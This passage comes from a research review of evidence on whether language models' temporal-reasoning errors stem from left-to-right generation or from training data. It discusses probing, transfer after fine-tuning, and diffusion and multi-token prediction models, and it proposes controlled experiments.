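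The 0% is less informative than it looks. Distributed alignment search normally swaps the contents of a subspace between two prompts, as *RAVEL* (2024) and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describe. If the subspace carries the start date, the swap should change the answer to fit the other prompt's start date. Fadnavis and colleagues instead searched for the subspace whose removal hurt performance most. Such a search tends to find a subspace the model needs, which may not be the one that represents or compares dates.

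After the removal, Gemma's answers no longer began with a number. The model could still produce numbers, since it answered every addition and counting question correctly, but its accuracy on subtraction questions fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. But the features most closely aligned with the subspace responded to forms of the verb "to be", which suggests that the subspace may partly represent the question's wording.

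The probe result is more reliable. Gemma didn't need the directions the probe read the date from, although it could have used another copy of the same information.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between what a model represents and what it uses. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find the digit at a given position when a number is written in another base. The usual method divides the number by a power of the base, and a probe could recover this quotient from the model's representation of the part of the prompt that specifies the position. But when they replaced the information passed from that part of the prompt to the answer with information from another prompt, the answer changed only if the other prompt specified a different position. Changing the number or the base had no effect, so the quotient wasn't reaching the answer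 by that route.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) studied how models represent the time scale of a situation, from one day to 500 years. The attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that represented time scale most strongly were almost entirely different from those that controlled the model's behaviour.

But models do sometimes use the temporal information that researchers find in them. *Shape Happens* reports that adding noise to subspaces that represent temporal concepts, such as months, lowered accuracy significantly, while adding noise to random subspaces had little effect. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a model uses a representation.

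### What an internal test of deduction would have to find

Suppose a prompt states that A is before B and B is before C. To show that the model deduces the relation between A and C, researchers would have to find the activations that represent each premise and those that represent the unstated conclusion. Replacing one premise's activations with those of a different premise from another prompt should change the conclusion as the rules of composition require. Replacing the conclusion's activations should change the answer but not the premises. In the storm example, researchers would also have to find the candidate relations from each path and the step that keeps only "overlaps".

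They would need to rule out simpler ways of getting the answer. *Position* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that can only pick out the name that hasn't been repeated and copy the words that followed it. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," it would correctly continue with "Sam made dinner". It would also give that answer if the first sentence were "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner", because it doesn't use the logic.

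Probes can be misleading here too. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-14B could distinguish deductive questions from two other kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the three kinds came from different benchmarks, and once they corrected for the benchmark, number of answer options and response length, the probe did no better than chance.

The closest existing test for time uses months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the standard swapping method to Llama, with prompts such as "three months after January" and "one month after July". Swapping the month from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from August to February, and swapping in the result should change it to April. The starting month and the number of months occupied separate small subspaces just before one component in layer 18, and researchers could swap the result just after it.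 The test locates a step that produces new information from two given facts, but that step is addition, not the composition of temporal relations.

In *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted a model's internal representation of when a sound occurred, and its answers moved towards "before" or "after" accordingly. This shows that the model used the representation to order events, which requires a comparison but no chain of premises. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how Qwen3-8B evaluates short true-or-false formulas. The stated facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late ones. There seems to be no comparable study of interval relations in a large model. According to *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and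 large language models* (2025), it is still unclear how large models infer "A before C" from a chain of premises.

One result points to a failure in combining steps. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) reports that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, got 96% of questions right when they required one weekday shift, such as counting two days from Monday, but only 36% when they required two. Guessing would get 14% right. In a separate test, a probe on the model's deep layers could still recover a weekday mentioned in the prompt. Because the model had to answer immediately, the drop in accuracy fits the theoretical limit on computation per token better than a general inability to deduce.

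To explain errors, researchers would also have to study the questions that models get wrong. Ablation mostly shows what a model needs for its correct answers, and Gemma got 58% of the duration questions wrong before Fadnavis and colleagues removed anything. Researchers could take a question the model got wrong and replace its internal representation of the date with one from a prompt where the model clearly had the right date. If the answer became correct, the fault was probably in the representation, and if it stayed wrong, the fault was more likely in a later step, such as the calculation or deduction.

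## Changing the training data while keeping the architecture

If a model that writes one token at a time fails a temporal test but passes after training on different data, its architecture didn't make the failure inevitable. T5, for example, calculated dates perfectly after enough training. But a higher score alone is little proof of better reasoning, because the model may have learned the answer format, as Marín's fine-tuned models may have done, or learned to spot the easiest cases, as those of Khalid and colleagues largely did. To show better reasoning, the gain has to carry over to new problems that need the same reasoning.

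*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) shows how much this matters. It tests clock arithmetic in awkward cases, such as the night the clocks go forward, when one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. The researchers trained open models on 60,011 program-generated questions. They then tested the models on new questions from the same program and on a more natural set of 500 questions that GPT-5 Pro wrote and people checked. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. For the "before" scores, the prompts explained the answer format.

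| Model | Program's questions, before | Program's questions, after | Natural questions, before | Natural questions, after | Natural questions, eight examples in the prompt and no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 81.4 | 20.8 | 45.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 | 86.6 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4 | 35.8 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 36.6 | 46.4 |

All three models improved greatly on the program's questions, so their architecture wasn't what had limited them there. On the natural questions, Phi-4 got worse, and eight worked examples helped Llama and Phi-4 more than 60,000 training questions did. A change of format explains a little of this, because the answers to questions about week numbers were week labels in training but dates in the natural test. That affects only 25 of the 500 questions.

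### Four training sets and four tests

*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) tested transfer more systematically. Researchers often divide temporal reasoning into arithmetic, such as calculating a duration, and semantics, such as working out which event came first. If these are two real abilities, training a model on one arithmetic test should improve its performance on another.

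The researchers used the arithmetic and semantic parts of *Test of Time*, and divided the tasks in TRAM, a multiple-choice benchmark, into arithmetic and semantic sets too. They then trained six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the four sets. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model wrote eight answers to each question, with no restrictions on its reasoning, a program checked the answers, and the training made the better ones more likely.

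The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantics | *Test of Time* arithmetic | *Test of Time* semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantics | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| *Test of Time* arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| *Test of Time* semantics | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

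Every model improved on the test it was trained for, by 6.8 to 23.1 points on average. On the other benchmark's test of supposedly the same ability, the average change ranged from −3.2 to +1.1 points. For most combinations of different benchmarks, about as many models got worse as got better.

The one large transfer gain, from TRAM arithmetic to TRAM semantics, came mostly from learning the answer format. Abbood and colleagues read the responses and found that training on either half of TRAM taught the models to state their choice in a form the scoring program could read. Before training, the weakest model scored 10% on TRAM semantics, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The average gain was 11.1 points but the median was only 1.9, so one or two models must account for most of the average.

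Learning the answer format probably inflates the gains on the trained sets too. Training on TRAM semantics raised its test score by 15.2 points on average, but the median gain was 5.0. If much of the improvement came from stating answers in the expected format, the models gained less temporal skill than the table suggests, so they had less to transfer.

Abbood and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that models earned the most for wrong answers in the right format. This lowered scores on the trained sets by 13 to 26 points, and the losses spread further to other tests than the gains had. Models trained to fail at *Test of Time* arithmetic lost 12 points on its semantic part and 10 on TRAM arithmetic. This could mean that the tests require some of the same abilities after all, but the models may just have learned to answer wrongly in general.

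### What the questions demand

To find out which abilities the benchmarks require, Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. The ratings didn't separate arithmetic questions from semantic ones. In *Test of Time*, 679 semantic questions were rated 3 or higher for quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 arithmetic questions.

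Logic and calculation were rarely the main difficulty. Across 8,530 training questions from nine datasets, quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in 15 and logical reasoning in one.

They used the ratings to measure what the models had learned. For each demand, they took the questions where no other demand was rated higher, plotted accuracy against the rating and fitted a curve. The area under the curve is the model's score for the corresponding ability. Before training, scores ranged from about 0.9 to 3.7.

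Abbood and colleagues then trained the models on six sets of questions chosen by their logical and quantitative ratings. The biggest average gains were in everyday knowledge, social science knowledge and understanding of text, even when the training questions leaned towards logic or calculation. They conclude that current benchmarks mostly reward models for remembering how time typically works.

The gains varied widely between models. Averaged over the six training sets, the score for everyday knowledge rose by about 1.1 for the smaller Llama model and 0.9 for the larger, but by less than 0.2 for each of the other four models. The Llama models also had the lowest accuracy before training, so they may have had the most to gain from better formatting. With five of the six training sets, the smaller Gemma model improved more in logical reasoning than in any other ability.

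The ratings are also uncertain. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the same questions, it gave everyday knowledge an average of 0.36, compared with GPT-4o's 1.96, and the two agreed less than chance would predict. GPT-4o seems to have rated how specialised a question's topic was, even when the prompt supplied all the facts. With Gemini's ratings, knowledge of the social sciences usually improved the most, and logical and quantitative reasoning still improved little.

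Knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The semantic questions in *Test of Time* use only invented facts, yet the median model got just 42.5% of them right before training.

To test logical ability more directly, Abbood and colleagues also trained the models on 428 hard reasoning questions unrelated to time, taken from exams, maths competitions, chemistry tests and logic puzzles. The scores for logical and quantitative reasoning each rose by 0.15, more than for any other ability. Accuracy on the temporal questions fell by 0.06 points on average, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.23 to +0.55.

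This is evidence that weak logic does not limit these models on ordinary temporal benchmarks. But a gain of 0.15 is small, and logical reasoning was the highest or joint-highest demand in only about 9% of the temporal training questions, so better logic could hardly have raised the overall score much. The experiment also provides little evidence about puzzles that require a model to combine several paths, where deduction is clearly difficult.

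### Two readings of the failure to transfer

A defender of the autoregressive explanation could say that it predicts exactly these results. Six models from three families each learned the specific test and almost nothing general, as we might expect if token-by-token models can learn only surface patterns.

The data explanation fits equally well. Each model trained for only 400 steps, on questions of one style. The two benchmarks also have little in common, even where their labels match. TRAM's arithmetic half includes questions about how often things usually happen, while the arithmetic half of *Test of Time* includes scheduling and time zones. A person who practiced on one might not get much better at the other either.

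Results from other subjects favour the data explanation. Abbood and colleagues point out that the same kind of reinforcement learning does transfer between maths benchmarks. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports similar transfer for questions that require combining several facts. Small models trained on computer-generated problems, such as family trees and puzzles about liars, improved on all five sets of more realistic questions, which shared no facts with the training data.

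That study also included a control that Abbood and colleagues lacked, in which some models earned rewards only for putting an answer between the right tags, whether or not it was correct. This training didn't improve Qwen3, so learning the format can't explain Qwen3's gains, but it substantially improved an older and smaller Qwen model. All these models write one token at a time, so autoregression doesn't prevent transfer in general. It could still make transfer harder for temporal problems, but nobody has given a good reason why it would.

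Larger models may also transfer more of what they learn to other tests. Training Qwen3-32B on TRAM arithmetic raised its score on that test by 3.9 points and on *Test of Time* arithmetic by 3.7. The second gain is about 17 of 462 questions in a single run, so Abbood and colleagues rightly call it tentative. They also ran the main Qwen models with thinking mode off, and a model that has already learned to reason at length might respond differently to the same training.

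### Rewards for dating the news

Most other attempts to train models for temporal reasoning don't test transfer this strictly. *Learning to Reason Over Time* (2025), which introduced TISER, trained models on several datasets at once and tested them on held-out questions from the same datasets. *Temp-R1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to questions about databases of dated facts. It starts with hard questions instead of the usual easy ones to discourage shortcuts, which would be a useful precaution in any test of transfer.

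The boldest claim is in *Time-R1* (2025), for which Liu, Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on *New York Times* headlines and summaries from 2016 to 2023. The model had to date an event, estimate the gap between two events, put three events in order, or fill in a missing month or year. Its average score rose from 0.24 to about 0.65, slightly above that of DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 200 times larger.

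This is a large gain with no change in architecture, but the scores mostly measure how well the model assigns dates. In the ordering task, 60% of the accuracy score comes from the three dates and 40% from the order. A model that has learned to guess when a headline appeared will therefore score well even if its deduction is no better. The test articles also came from the same newspaper.

Next, Liu and colleagues trained the model to predict when later news would happen, and tested it on articles from August 2024 to February 2025. An answer that is d months off earns e^(−0.1d) points, plus up to 0.1 for formatting. The trained model scored 0.778, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 0.750. But suppose the articles fall evenly over the seven months. A program that always answers "November 2024" is then off by 0, 1, 2 or 3 months, and before any formatting points it scores

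(1 + 2 × (0.905 + 0.819 + 0.741)) / 7 ≈ 0.85

The program has the advantage of knowing the range of dates. Even so, scoring below a constant answer is weak evidence of reasoning about the future.

To test generalisation, Liu and colleagues had the model invent headlines for future months and measured how similar in meaning they were to real headlines. The model scored 48.9%, compared with 47.7% before any training. Writing a plausible headline requires no deduction about time, so this test can't show whether temporal reasoning transferred.

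### How often the training text mentions a date

If gaps in the training data cause errors, models should do worse on dates and orderings that are rare in that data. *Date Fragments* reported weaker results for older and future dates. In 2023, Tan and colleagues found that two of three models did worse on simple questions about years before 2000 or after 2020. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in a public training corpus and found that, on tasks that included converting units of time, models calculated more accurately with common numbers than with rare ones.

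The Japanese calendar is a useful test of date arithmetic because its year count restarts with each emperor's era. Ten years after September 19, Heisei 27 (2015), the date is September 19, Reiwa 7 (2025), because the Reiwa era began in 2019. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) asked models to add ten years to dates, with every answer falling in the next era. One Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, got 99% right when the answer was in Reiwa and 82% when it was in Heisei, but did poorly with the two earlier changes of era.

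That model's training text is public, so Sasaki and colleagues could count how often each era's years appear in it. The correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the later era was 0.996, but it rests on four changes of era in one model, and recent eras may differ in ways other than frequency. The model could convert ordinary years into Japanese ones almost perfectly for all the eras tested, so its failures came when it had to combine its knowledge of the calendar with addition.

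Frequency also affects which year a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers that year from the verb tense a model prefers after phrases like "In 2023 there", and finds that this preference follows how often years and tenses appear together in the training text. A model that treats the wrong year as the present could miscalculate "five years ago" even if its arithmetic were perfect.

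All of this evidence is correlational. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, controlled frequency directly by training small transformers from scratch on ordered lists, with one ordering far more common than the rest. They then gave the models a prompt stating the reverse order. When the models answered immediately, they usually followed the familiar order instead of the prompt, except for neighbouring items. They followed the prompt if they wrote out enough steps, and items further apart needed more steps.

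This shows that frequency alone can cause errors in deduction, and that writing more tokens can correct them. It also suggests a way to tell memory from deduction. Items that are far apart are easier to order from memory, because their remembered positions are easier to distinguish, but harder to order by working through a chain of stated facts, because the chain is longer. Russin and colleagues found both patterns in 15 of 18 large language models. Wallat and colleagues found that models ordered events more accurately when the dates were further apart, which looks like ordering from memory.

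### Training from scratch on timelines

In fine-tuning experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model had already learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they have generated.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the training data of 100-million-parameter models while keeping the architecture fixed. The models first learned from arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, then improved their results even on problems with 15 to 20, where they had almost always failed. Training on easier problems didn't enable them to solve harder ones.

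Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the first stage of training included a second setting, such as a zoo instead of a school. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, the skill failed to transfer to it during later reinforcement learning. At 1%, the skill transferred even to the hardest problems. The architecture was the same throughout, so the data determined whether the skill transferred. This might also explain the results of Abbood and colleagues, if their models had seen almost nothing like *Test of Time* before.

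The closest experiments on order use chains of before-and-after facts. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that small transformers trained only on comparisons between neighbouring items could also order distant ones. The models' internal representations placed the items along a line. But the models learned a single fixed order during training, whereas a temporal problem usually includes a new order in the prompt.

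Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained one-layer transformers on several separate chains and tested them on pairs further apart than any in training. Models that answered immediately did worse as the number of chains grew. Models that first wrote out a chain stayed accurate, but handled long chains less well. To double the length a model could learn, its width had to roughly double if it answered immediately and quadruple if it wrote out a chain first, because the relevant item was harder to pick out of a longer text.

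This partly supports the autoregressive explanation, since writing more had a downside. In a separate test, larger pre-trained models that wrote out logical proofs scored up to 50 points lower on the longest proofs than models that answered directly, often because they never finished. However, these models had learned from fixed proofs rather than through reinforcement learning. The experiment with chains is also easier than it sounds, because every false pair combined items from two different chains. A model only had to learn which items belonged together, not which came first.

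A cleaner experiment would use timelines of intervals. A program would generate each timeline at random and list some of the relations between its intervals, and the model would have to infer another. A solver would supply the correct answer. The intervals would have new, meaningless names in each problem, so memory of particular events couldn't help. Researchers would train models from scratch on timelines of, say, 3 to 10 intervals and test them on timelines of 11 to 40.

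The researchers would also control which combinations of relations appear in the training data. For example, if A meets B and B is before C, then A is before C. The training data could include "meets" and "before" in many problems but never combine them in this way. A model that had memorised a table of compositions would fail on this combination, while a model that compared endpoints could still get it right. They could then add the missing combination to 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the training problems and see at which level the errors disappear.

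Longer timelines also make prompts longer, and a model may fail just because it has never processed so much text. Adding irrelevant facts to some short training problems would help separate the effect of text length from the effect of deduction length. Some models should answer immediately and others should write out their steps, because theory predicts different limits for the two.

If wider coverage let the models solve much longer timelines, that would count heavily against the strong version of the autoregressive explanation. If errors on long timelines remained however wide the coverage, the cause could be token-by-token generation, model size, or the way transformers handle long inputs. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to use exactly the same timelines to train a model that generates text in another order.

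## Changing the architecture: models that do not write left to right

When every autoregressive model fails a test, comparing them with each other won't show whether writing left to right causes the failure. Testing that requires a model that generates text in some other way but is otherwise as similar as possible. The state-space and recurrent models in Marín's study don't qualify, because they also write one token after another.

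### How a diffusion model fills in an answer

Masked diffusion language models are the main alternative. In training, a program replaces a random share of the tokens in a text with masks, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate an answer, the program puts a row of masks after the prompt and repeats these steps until no masks are left:

1. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every masked position.
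2. The program chooses a position, either at random or because the model is most certain about it.
3. The program writes a token there and discards the predictions for the other positions.

Suppose a model has to put a walk, a speech, a film and a dinner in the order they happened. The film was third, the dinner came after it, and the speech wasn't first. The table shows how each kind of model could write the correct list.

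| Step | Left to right | Masked diffusion, most certain position first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk, ?, ?, ? | ?, ?, film, ? |
| 2 | walk, speech, ?, ? | ?, ?, film, dinner |
| 3 | walk, speech, film, ? | ?, speech, film, dinner |
| 4 | walk, speech, film, dinner | walk, speech, film, dinner |

The autoregressive model has to begin with "walk", which follows only from all three facts together. The diffusion model can begin with the film, whose position the first fact states, and each later step needs only one more fact. An autoregressive model gets much the same benefit from a chain of thought, because it can write "the film was third, so the dinner was fourth" before it starts the list.

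Standard masked diffusion is no better than a left-to-right model at taking back mistakes, because a token stays fixed once the program has written it. He, Welleck and Fried (2026) also point out in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* that left-to-right writing is a special case of this procedure, in which the program always fills the first mask. Researchers can therefore force a diffusion model to write left to right and see what it loses.

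### Large models on Sudoku and ordinary tasks

*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares five large diffusion models with two autoregressive Qwen3 models on eight benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. Scores are percentages correct, except for translation, which has its own 100-point scale.

| Model | Sudoku | School maths | Short Python programs | English–German translation |
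|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 8 | 87.4 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Dream (diffusion) | 75 | 77.8 | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 46 | 65.4 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Fast-dLLM (diffusion within blocks) | 1 | 83.4 | 49.0 | 43.6 |

Dream did far better than Qwen3-8B on Sudoku but worse on nearly everything else. Fast-dLLM, which writes blocks of text from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block, scored 1% on Sudoku. This fits the idea that being free to fill in any part of the grid helps with Sudoku, though Fast-dLLM's training also differed from Dream's.

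The comparison can't establish a cause. The models are similar in size, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but their training data differ. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Dream started as the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B and then trained on another 580 billion. Dream also used about 1,200 times as many operations as Qwen3-8B to answer the maths problems. Bertolani and colleagues reported each model's best result across several settings, and diffusion models have more settings to try. Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers, but the paper doesn't describe a test of that mode, so 8% may understate what it can do.

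Bertolani and colleagues compared small models trained on the same web text. The autoregressive one, GPT-2, predicted text better than any of the four diffusion models, but the researchers didn't test these small models on reasoning.

### Logic grids, rosters and schedules

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, fine-tuning LLaDA-8B and Meta's autoregressive LLaMA-3.1-8B on the same 30,000 examples for each of three tasks. In logic grids, the model uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what each person owns. In nurse rostering, it assigns a shift to every nurse on every day, under rules that include which shifts may follow each other. In job-shop scheduling, it orders jobs on several machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

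Both models wrote the finished table with one token per cell and no intermediate steps. The scores below are the percentage of grids and rosters that were entirely correct and the percentage of schedules that were as short as possible.

| Model and method | Logic grids | Nurse rosters | Job-shop schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, one answer | 34.6 | 13.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping several partial answers | 34.8 | 14.8 | 71.2 |
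| LLaDA-8B, most certain cell first | 78.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaDA-8B, with extra search | 90.4 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 24.4 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.0 |

The extra search relies on the probabilities that a diffusion model provides at every step. The program averages the probability of the model's top choice across all the empty cells. If three cells are empty and the top probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7. A low average suggests that the model has made a mistake. For grids and rosters, the program then starts again, tries several values for a cell, and undoes any entry that lowers the average. For schedules, it generates ten more and keeps the shortest.

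LLaMA's accuracy rose only from 34.6% to 36.6% when a checking program identified exactly which clues its logic grid violated and let it try again up to three times. But it hadn't been fine-tuned to revise, and it still had no room to write out intermediate steps.

The models in this study had the same size and fine-tuning data, but different pre-training. LLaDA also needed more computation per answer, because it processes the whole text again at every step. Neither model could write out intermediate steps, which probably hurt LLaMA more, since the first cell it writes may depend on every clue. In theory, a transformer has trouble in that position, and writing out steps removes the limit.

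The results for GPT-5.4 fit this. Reasoning before answering raised its score from 15.8% to 86.0% on the rosters, where it beat LLaDA, and by about 49 and 66 points on the other two tasks. It made these gains while writing one token at a time and without the 30,000 practice examples. But it is presumably far larger than LLaDA, so its wins and losses against LLaDA are weak evidence about architecture.

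Diffusion's advantage also depends on the task. In another test, the models had to find the shortest round trip through up to eight cities, where the distance from one city to another could differ from the distance back. Before any extra search, LLaMA found the shortest route 68.7% of the time and LLaDA 70.7%.

### Answering before reasoning

Writing left to right should hurt a model most when it has to state its answer before its reasoning. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested this on maths problems and on 1,000 new problems of their own, in which the model has to find numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. The table gives the accuracy on the new problems.

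| Model and order of writing | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA-8B, most certain position first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA-8B, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |
| LLaDA-8B, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |

LLaDA could put its answer at the start of its output and still fill it in late. It had written the answer by about step 10 of 256 with the simplest formula and by about step 203 with the hardest. The delay didn't always help, since LLaDA got only one of the 109 hardest problems right.

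Diffusion alone doesn't guarantee this robustness. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaDA lost at most about 4% of its accuracy when it had to answer first, but Dream lost 46% and Qwen 67%. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited its sensitivity to order from the autoregressive model it started as.

The last row of the table matters most for the disputed claim. When the program made LLaDA write left to right, LLaDA had to commit to its answer early, as Qwen did, yet it lost far less. Something other than the order of writing must account for most of the difference between the two models. LLaDA may have learned to do more before it writes, since at every step it also predicts the reasoning that will come after the answer.

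These models were similar in size but differed in their training data and the computation they used. Yu and colleagues also didn't include a reasoning model. Qwen's 91.8% was the best score in the study, so an autoregressive model that could reason first did better than LLaDA in any order.

### Predicting tokens that the model doesn't write yet

He and colleagues tested the idea that these extra predictions are what matter. They call the positions that a model predicts but doesn't yet write "latent tokens". In a diffusion model, the calculations at each masked position can use those at the others. In the ordering puzzle, the model can use its calculations for the third and fourth places to help it fill the first, before it has written anything.

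To measure how much this helps, they trained a diffusion model whose masked positions couldn't draw on each other. With the most certain position first, its accuracy was lower on all three tasks:

- On Sudoku, it scored 68.1% instead of 80.2%.
- On logic grids, it scored 71.5% instead of 96.9%.
- On Countdown, in which the model combines five numbers to reach a target, it scored 18.4% instead of 27.3%.

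They then gave latent tokens to an autoregressive model. An ordinary one learns by minimising the following loss at each position t:

−log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The new version also has to predict every later token, up to the end of the text at position L, from the same earlier ones:

−[log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + … + log P(x_L | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

This is multi-token prediction. When the model generates an answer, the program keeps only the next token and discards the other predictions, so the output still appears from left to right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

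| Model | Make a valid Sudoku grid | Solve a Sudoku | Logic grids | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive | 27.4 | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Autoregressive with multi-token prediction | 78.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 40.5 | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion, most certain position first | 86.4 | 80.2 | 97 | 27.3 |

The share of Sudokus solved rose from 5.5% to 53.6% while the model still wrote left to right, so that order can't explain most of the ordinary model's failures on the task. The autoregressive model with multi-token prediction also beat the diffusion model that wrote in random order on three of the four tasks, so left to right isn't an especially bad order.

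Besides having a different loss, the new version let positions attend in both directions and did extra computation on the masks. To separate these effects, He and colleagues trained models with the same design and extra positions, but applied the loss only to the next token. They tested them on Sudoku grids with 36 rows and columns. As the number of extra positions grew, these models got worse, while the models that had to predict the later tokens got better. So the benefit came from learning to look ahead, at least on this task. Predicting several tokens at once also helped on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task, which supports the same conclusion.

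Order still matters, since the same diffusion model solved 12.1% of the Sudokus when it filled cells in random order and 80.2% when it began with the cells it was most certain about. Multi-token prediction closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary autoregressive model and the best diffusion result in generating valid Sudoku grids, and 64% in solving Sudoku puzzles. It closed only 33% of the gap on logic grids and 24% on Countdown. Lookahead in training seems to be the larger factor in Sudoku, but the freedom to choose an order may matter more on the other two tasks.

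This is the best-matched of the four studies. For each task, He and colleagues trained models of the same size from scratch on the same data. The ordinary autoregressive model got fewer rounds of training on Countdown because it had begun to overfit. Computation was not equal, since multi-token prediction and diffusion also process the masked positions. The models had only about 6 to 46 million parameters. None was a reasoning model or could write a chain of thought before its answer. He and colleagues mention that training on solutions in the order in which a solver found them can also help autoregressive models. Such training is close to giving them a chain of thought.

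### Has anyone tested such a model on time?

No published study seems to have tested a diffusion language model on ordering events, relating intervals or calculating dates. The nurse roster puzzles come closest. Each has exactly one solution, and some of the rules concern consecutive days. But the days are fixed columns in a table, so the model never has to work out when anything happened.

Sudoku results aren't evidence about temporal reasoning either. Sudoku and algebraic closure both involve crossing out candidates until one is left, so a model that is good at one might be good at the other. But a Sudoku answer has 81 cells, while the answer to an interval question is usually a single relation. If that relation is one token and the model answers directly, there is no writing order to choose. Any advantage for a diffusion model would have to come from how it reads the facts, what it learned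 in training, or how it arranges its intermediate steps.

Looped models, another alternative to the standard transformer, run the same layers several times before producing a token. One example in *LoopCD* (2026) has two layers at the start, four that run 32 times and two at the end, which gives 132 layers of processing. It still predicts the next token from the earlier ones, so experiments with it test the limit on computation per token rather than the effect of writing left to right. According to *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), researchers have also trained recurrent models from scratch on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Looped models also seem not to have been tested on temporal problems.

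Some non-autoregressive networks have solved interval problems, but they aren't language models. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) describes a network that takes the graph of facts as input and outputs one relation. For each interval, the network keeps a probability for each of its possible relations to the starting interval. It composes these probabilities along each path, and where two paths meet, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each relation.

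In a simplified version of the storm example, the first path gives a probability of one third each to "overlaps", "starts" and "during". The second gives one third each to "overlaps", "finished by" and "contains". Taking the smaller value for each relation leaves one third for "overlaps" and zero for everything else, so rescaling gives "overlaps" a probability of 1.

Khalid and Schockaert trained the network on puzzles with up to three paths of up to four facts each, and it did better on longer puzzles than the other models they tested. On the spatial version, it averaged 96% and got 80% right with three paths of nine facts. But its design imitates algebraic closure, so its success is weak evidence about whether the order of writing matters. When Khalid and Schockaert removed the requirement that its internal values be probabilities, the spatial average fell to 38%, even though that version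 didn't write left to right either.

### A matched test

The from-scratch experiment with generated timelines becomes a direct test of the claim if researchers also vary how the models write, while keeping the data, the number of parameters and the total computation the same. It needs four conditions:

- an ordinary autoregressive model
- an autoregressive model with multi-token prediction
- a diffusion model that fills in the most certain position first
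- the same diffusion model, forced to write left to right.

The models being compared should all be able to read the facts in both directions. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from how they read the problem rather than how they write the answer.

The puzzles that Khalid and colleagues used are a good starting point. Researchers could train the models on puzzles with up to three paths of two to four facts each, then test them on puzzles with up to four paths of ten or more facts each. They would plot accuracy against path length, with a separate line for each number of paths. They could also plot accuracy against the number of times a solver must intersect two sets of candidates, since o3-mini's accuracy fell roughly linearly as that number grew.

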